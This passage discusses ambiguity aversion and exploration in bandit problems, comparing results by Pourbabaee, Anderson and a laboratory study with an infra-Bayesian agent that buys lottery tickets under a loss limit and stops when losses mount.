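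In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, Pourbabaee (2021) studied a Hansen–Sargent agent that does look ahead. The agent divides its time between an option whose returns it understands and one whose returns are ambiguous. It tries the ambiguous option only if its belief in that option is above a cutoff, which rises with the agent's aversion to ambiguity. In this model, fear of the worst case acts as a fixed penalty on trying the ambiguous option, whatever the agent currently believes.

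The penalty form similarly lowers the value of a ticket, by about 1/(8θ), so at θ = 5 an expected gain of 0.05 shrinks to 0.025. An agent that looks ahead has a reason to experiment, but if it is fearful enough it still won't start, so it never gets the data that might reassure it.

Anderson (2012), who is not the Evan Anderson of the 2003 paper, reached a related conclusion using the Gittins index. This index is the sure payoff that an agent considers as good as an uncertain option it can keep trying. Ambiguity-averse agents have an index below the optimal level, so they appear to undervalue what they could learn from experimenting.

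However, ambiguity aversion does not always discourage learning. *Learning under ambiguity*, a laboratory study with 114 subjects that shares its title with Epstein and Schneider's article, tests a model in which people pay to sample evidence before they bet. In this model, moderate ambiguity makes them sample for longer, while extreme ambiguity aversion stops them from sampling at all. A ticket buyer, by contrast, can gather evidence only by taking the bet they are worried about.

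The infra-Bayesian agent with a loss limit does not need to change its policy. It used only the results of tickets it had bought, so both guarantees still hold. Kosoy's algorithm would also start by buying both tickets, because it acts on whichever remaining hypothesis guarantees the most, and B guarantees more than A. Infra-Bayesianism does not ensure exploration either. The agent explores because one of its hypotheses makes the odd tickets look worth buying, and an agent that had only hypothesis A would never buy an odd ticket or see an odd bit.

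Patience matters for both approaches. Lanzani's proof that his rule is consistent does not cover problems in which an agent has to try an action to learn about it. He says that in such problems consistency holds for sufficiently patient agents but should not be expected from impatient ones. The infra-Bayesian agent likewise needs enough days left to justify risking 20.

The infra-Bayesian agent can also miss an improvement after it has stopped. If the first 45 odd-numbered bits are 0 and all later ones are fair, it stops on day 45 and forgoes about 498 in expected winnings. It could give itself a new allowance of 20 every 1,000 days, but it could then lose up to 204 over ten allowances, which would reduce the 0.05 a day that A guarantees by about 0.02.
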